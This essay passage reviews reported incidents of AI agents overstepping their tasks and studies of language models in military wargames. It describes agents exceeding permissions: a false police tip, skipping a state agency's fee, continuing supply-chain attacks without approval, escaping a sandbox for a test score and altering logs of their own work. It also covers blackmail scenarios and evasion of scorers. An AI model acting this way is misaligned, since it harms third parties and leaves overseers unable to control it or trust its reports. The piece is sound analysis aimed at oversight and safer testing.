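In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure and said it had found no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. It took a harsher view in September, in an alignment assessment that covered a fourth incident. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four came from the same partner's tests. The assessment identified two recurring problems, which Security Affairs' *A New Claude‘s Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* explains. One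 is biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence selectively to reach whatever conclusion lets it keep working. The other is recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish the assigned task.

The two judgements are compatible, because the open connection gave the models the opportunity and their reasoning determined what they did with it. Someone who had been told that a building was a film set might break a window without being careless, but doing so after meeting the residents would be careless. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access for an independent investigation, which should be more reliable than a company's assessment of its own product.

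In October Anthropic disclosed a milder group of cases. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, reports that the company listed four types of behaviour, including exploiting basic software flaws and submitting forms that the models should have left alone. Some cases involved the websites of federal, state or local agencies. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had been told to perform example tasks on random web pages, came across an unsolved homicide and sent the police a false tip about seeing someone who matched the description. The Philadelphia police said that the tip had been flagged as spam, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. Another model, Mythos 5, needed data for a statistics task and got it from a state agency's website without paying the usual fee.

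These evaluations sent models to live websites on purpose, so the weak point was the test's design. Several cases also happened during regular use of agents, according to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article on AI in defence. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal, and again the models were pursuing their assigned tasks. Anthropic has since moved some tests offline and restricted what its models can do on the internet. A false police tip is not a catastrophe, but it is useful evidence of an agent overstepping on an easy task when nothing prevented it from doing so.

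### Do newer models behave better?

Anthropic was cautiously encouraged that its newest model was the only one of the three to stop by itself, though it acknowledges that the comparison covers three models in three different situations. If agents become better behaved as they become more capable, an army that waits a year before connecting one to its networks will be safer.

AISI's later tests of OpenAI's models point the other way. In September AISI published an evaluation, run entirely in simulation, in which agents could attack software suppliers outside their assigned scope. GPT-6 Astra made these unsanctioned attacks more often than OpenAI's previous models did.

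Part of the difference may be skill, because a more capable model can find more ways to attack. That explanation hardly matters to an army, because an agent that oversteps is more dangerous if it is competent. Skill less easily explains the evidence that Astra sometimes disregards the need for permission. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post from the security company Socket, says that outside evaluators saw the model ask for approval, receive none and sometimes continue anyway. Simulated tests cannot establish how often Astra would do this in ordinary use.

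### Has an agent pursued a goal of its own?

Investigators did not report any agent in these incidents pursuing something unrelated to its task, such as money, power or its own survival. Anthropic reported that its models had not copied themselves out of the test environment or deliberately tried to escape. AISI's agents did not try to break out of their isolated machines. OpenAI's agents did break out, but in pursuit of a test score. The attack on Hugging Face wound down on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended.

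Evidence that models pursue goals of their own comes from invented scenarios. Anthropic uses "agentic misalignment" for cases in which a model pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model from its developers. In earlier experiments, leading models took harmful actions in fictional situations involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. Because the researchers designed these situations to create a conflict, the experiments help show what a model might do but are a poor guide to how often it would do it. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail scenario.

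This is moderately reassuring about the risk of a takeover, because an agent that is only trying to finish its task has less reason to keep resisting once the task is over. But the agents still showed several abilities that a takeover needs. They found other routes when people blocked one, considered what the scorer could see, and in one case recruited hundreds of other agents. They did this for a trivial goal, and would presumably use the same abilities for a worse one.

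### Language models in simulated crises

Experiments in which language models play national leaders raise a different worry, that a model might recommend or order attacks too readily. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early study. It simulated 14 days of interaction among eight imaginary nations, all run by the same model. Each day, the nations could message one another and chose actions from a fixed list that ran from peace talks to a full nuclear attack. Some simulations began in peacetime, others with an invasion or a cyberattack.

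The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harm. All five escalated, often in sudden and hard-to-predict ways, and they tended to start arms races. None showed a statistically significant tendency to de-escalate in any of the three settings. Nuclear attacks were rare. GPT-4-Base was the most dangerous model, and one of its explanations for using nuclear weapons was essentially that it had them.

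Rivera and colleagues had no human players for comparison. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts play a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had language models play the same crisis separately. People and models agreed on many choices, but the models could be more aggressive, and small changes to their instructions made a large difference. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to its decisions. The models were therefore poor stand-ins for particular people, which matters to anyone who wants to use them to predict an enemy's actions.

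Language models' tendency to recommend escalation varies with the model and the country in question. In the 2025 *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD) Benchmark*, Jensen and colleagues tested seven models on 400 scenarios written by experts. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smallest Llama 3.1 model recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did. The models also tended to recommend less escalation for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain.

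Elbaum and Panter challenged the early study in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*. They used its design with two simple changes that need no technical skill, and found much less escalation throughout the game. They concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security work were premature. Their result suggests that a careful user can control much of the escalation, but it is less reassuring about officers who use a chatbot without knowing about the two changes.

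In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model announced what it would do, then chose its actual move from options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind intended for the battlefield. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare. No model conceded or withdrew, although some reduced the violence for a time. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive in games with a deadline.

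The rise from "rare" in 2024 to 95% in 2026 does not show a trend, because the two studies used different games. Rivera and colleagues included simulations that began in peacetime among eight countries, whereas Payne started with two nuclear rivals already in a crisis. His rules also included accidents that made an action more severe than the player had chosen. The same models might have produced a much lower figure in a different game. The finding about deadlines is probably more useful than the 95% figure, because real crises have deadlines too, and a model that looked cautious in a test without them might not stay cautious.

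### Why a violent game is weak evidence of misalignment

These experiments are relevant to armies that use language models as advisers, because a staff officer who asks for options during a crisis is putting nearly the same question to the same model. If the model leans towards escalation, its list of options may start with a strike and leave out the concession that would have ended the crisis. Two headquarters using different models could receive different advice without knowing why. A war that began this way would be an accident or an escalation, and a commander would have made each decision.

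The games are much weaker evidence of misalignment. The experimenters told each model to act as a leader with interests to defend, so a model that launched missiles was pursuing an objective they had given it, perhaps stupidly. People also launch missiles in wargames, which doesn't show that they want a nuclear war. The models may also have imitated their training text, since historians and novelists write far more about crises that escalated than about crises that died down.

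Payne's models sometimes announced one intention and acted on another. But they were deceiving an opponent, not the researchers, and the game allowed it, so a competent human player would have done the same. Evidence of misalignment would look more like a model that escalates despite clear orders to avoid it and conceals this from the people who gave the orders. Elbaum and Panter's result counts mildly against misalignment as an explanation for escalation, because a tendency that users can reduce with simple changes doesn't look like an aim that the model holds against their wishes.

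The simulated wars bear on what a misaligned agent could do, because an agent that can anticipate an opponent's beliefs and mislead him could also mislead its own officers.

### The drone that did not kill its operator

One story that seems to combine weapons and misalignment still circulates as fact. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then in charge of AI testing and operations for the US Air Force, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. He described a simulation in which a drone earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, but a human operator had the final say on each attack. The drone lost points when the operator refused an attack, so it killed him. After engineers trained it not to kill him, it destroyed the communications tower through which he stopped its attacks.

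Newspapers around the world reported this as a real test. Hamilton then told the Society that he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. He said the Air Force had never run the experiment and would not need to in order to see that the outcome was plausible. The Air Force also denied that any such simulation had happened.

The story is therefore an argument about badly chosen rewards and has no value as evidence. The argument is reasonable, and the Hugging Face incident is the closest thing to a real example. Those agents also had a score to earn and an obstacle in the way, and they attacked an outside company to get past it. But the obstacle was a program, and no agent attacked a person.

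### What carries over to military systems

No public case involves a general agent exceeding its scope with a weapon, a jammer or a targeting system. In the closest military incident, the near-boarding of the Chinese ship, a chatbot made a mistake, but no agent acted by itself. Armed forces test their systems in secret, so the lack of public cases is weak evidence that none exist. Without public cases, any claim about weapons has to be inferred from agents' behavior with computer tools.

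This evidence applies most directly to military cyber agents of the sort that Dubber and Lazar describe. AISI stresses that the public does not use these models under its test conditions, which include open internet access and no classifiers. But a military unit that attacks enemy networks would probably want those conditions, because it could not use a model that refuses to attack. The unit would also give its agent hard targets, and agents seem to overstep most when tasks are difficult or impossible.

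Military agents could also confuse simulation with reality, because armies rehearse operations on the same software they use to conduct them. An agent that has run a strike plan in fifty exercises might mistake the real strike for another exercise. Anthropic's incidents suggest that telling the agent whether an operation is real will not be enough if the statement is wrong or the agent finds reasons to disbelieve it.

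The rates do not carry over to military systems. The figure of ten runs in 122 comes from one challenge, a few models and instructions that were sometimes faulty, and AISI compared Astra with earlier models only in simulation. An agent that can only recommend targets to an officer has fewer ways to overstep than one with an open internet connection. But the people who stopped AISI's agent did not depend on it for information; the volunteer, for example, could read the code himself. An officer who learns about the battle only through the agent would be in a worse position to refuse its recommendations.

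OpenAI's agents tried to alter the accounts of their own work, so a commander who checks an agent by reading its log may learn very little. The Eurasia Review article recommends that armies keep independent records of every permission and action, and protect those records from the AI they are supervising. It also proposes testing agents on tasks that they can finish only by exceeding their permission, and failing any agent that finishes. ExploitGym's broken tasks accidentally became such a test. Armies could run one deliberately, in a simulation with no live connections, before they attach an agent to a drone.
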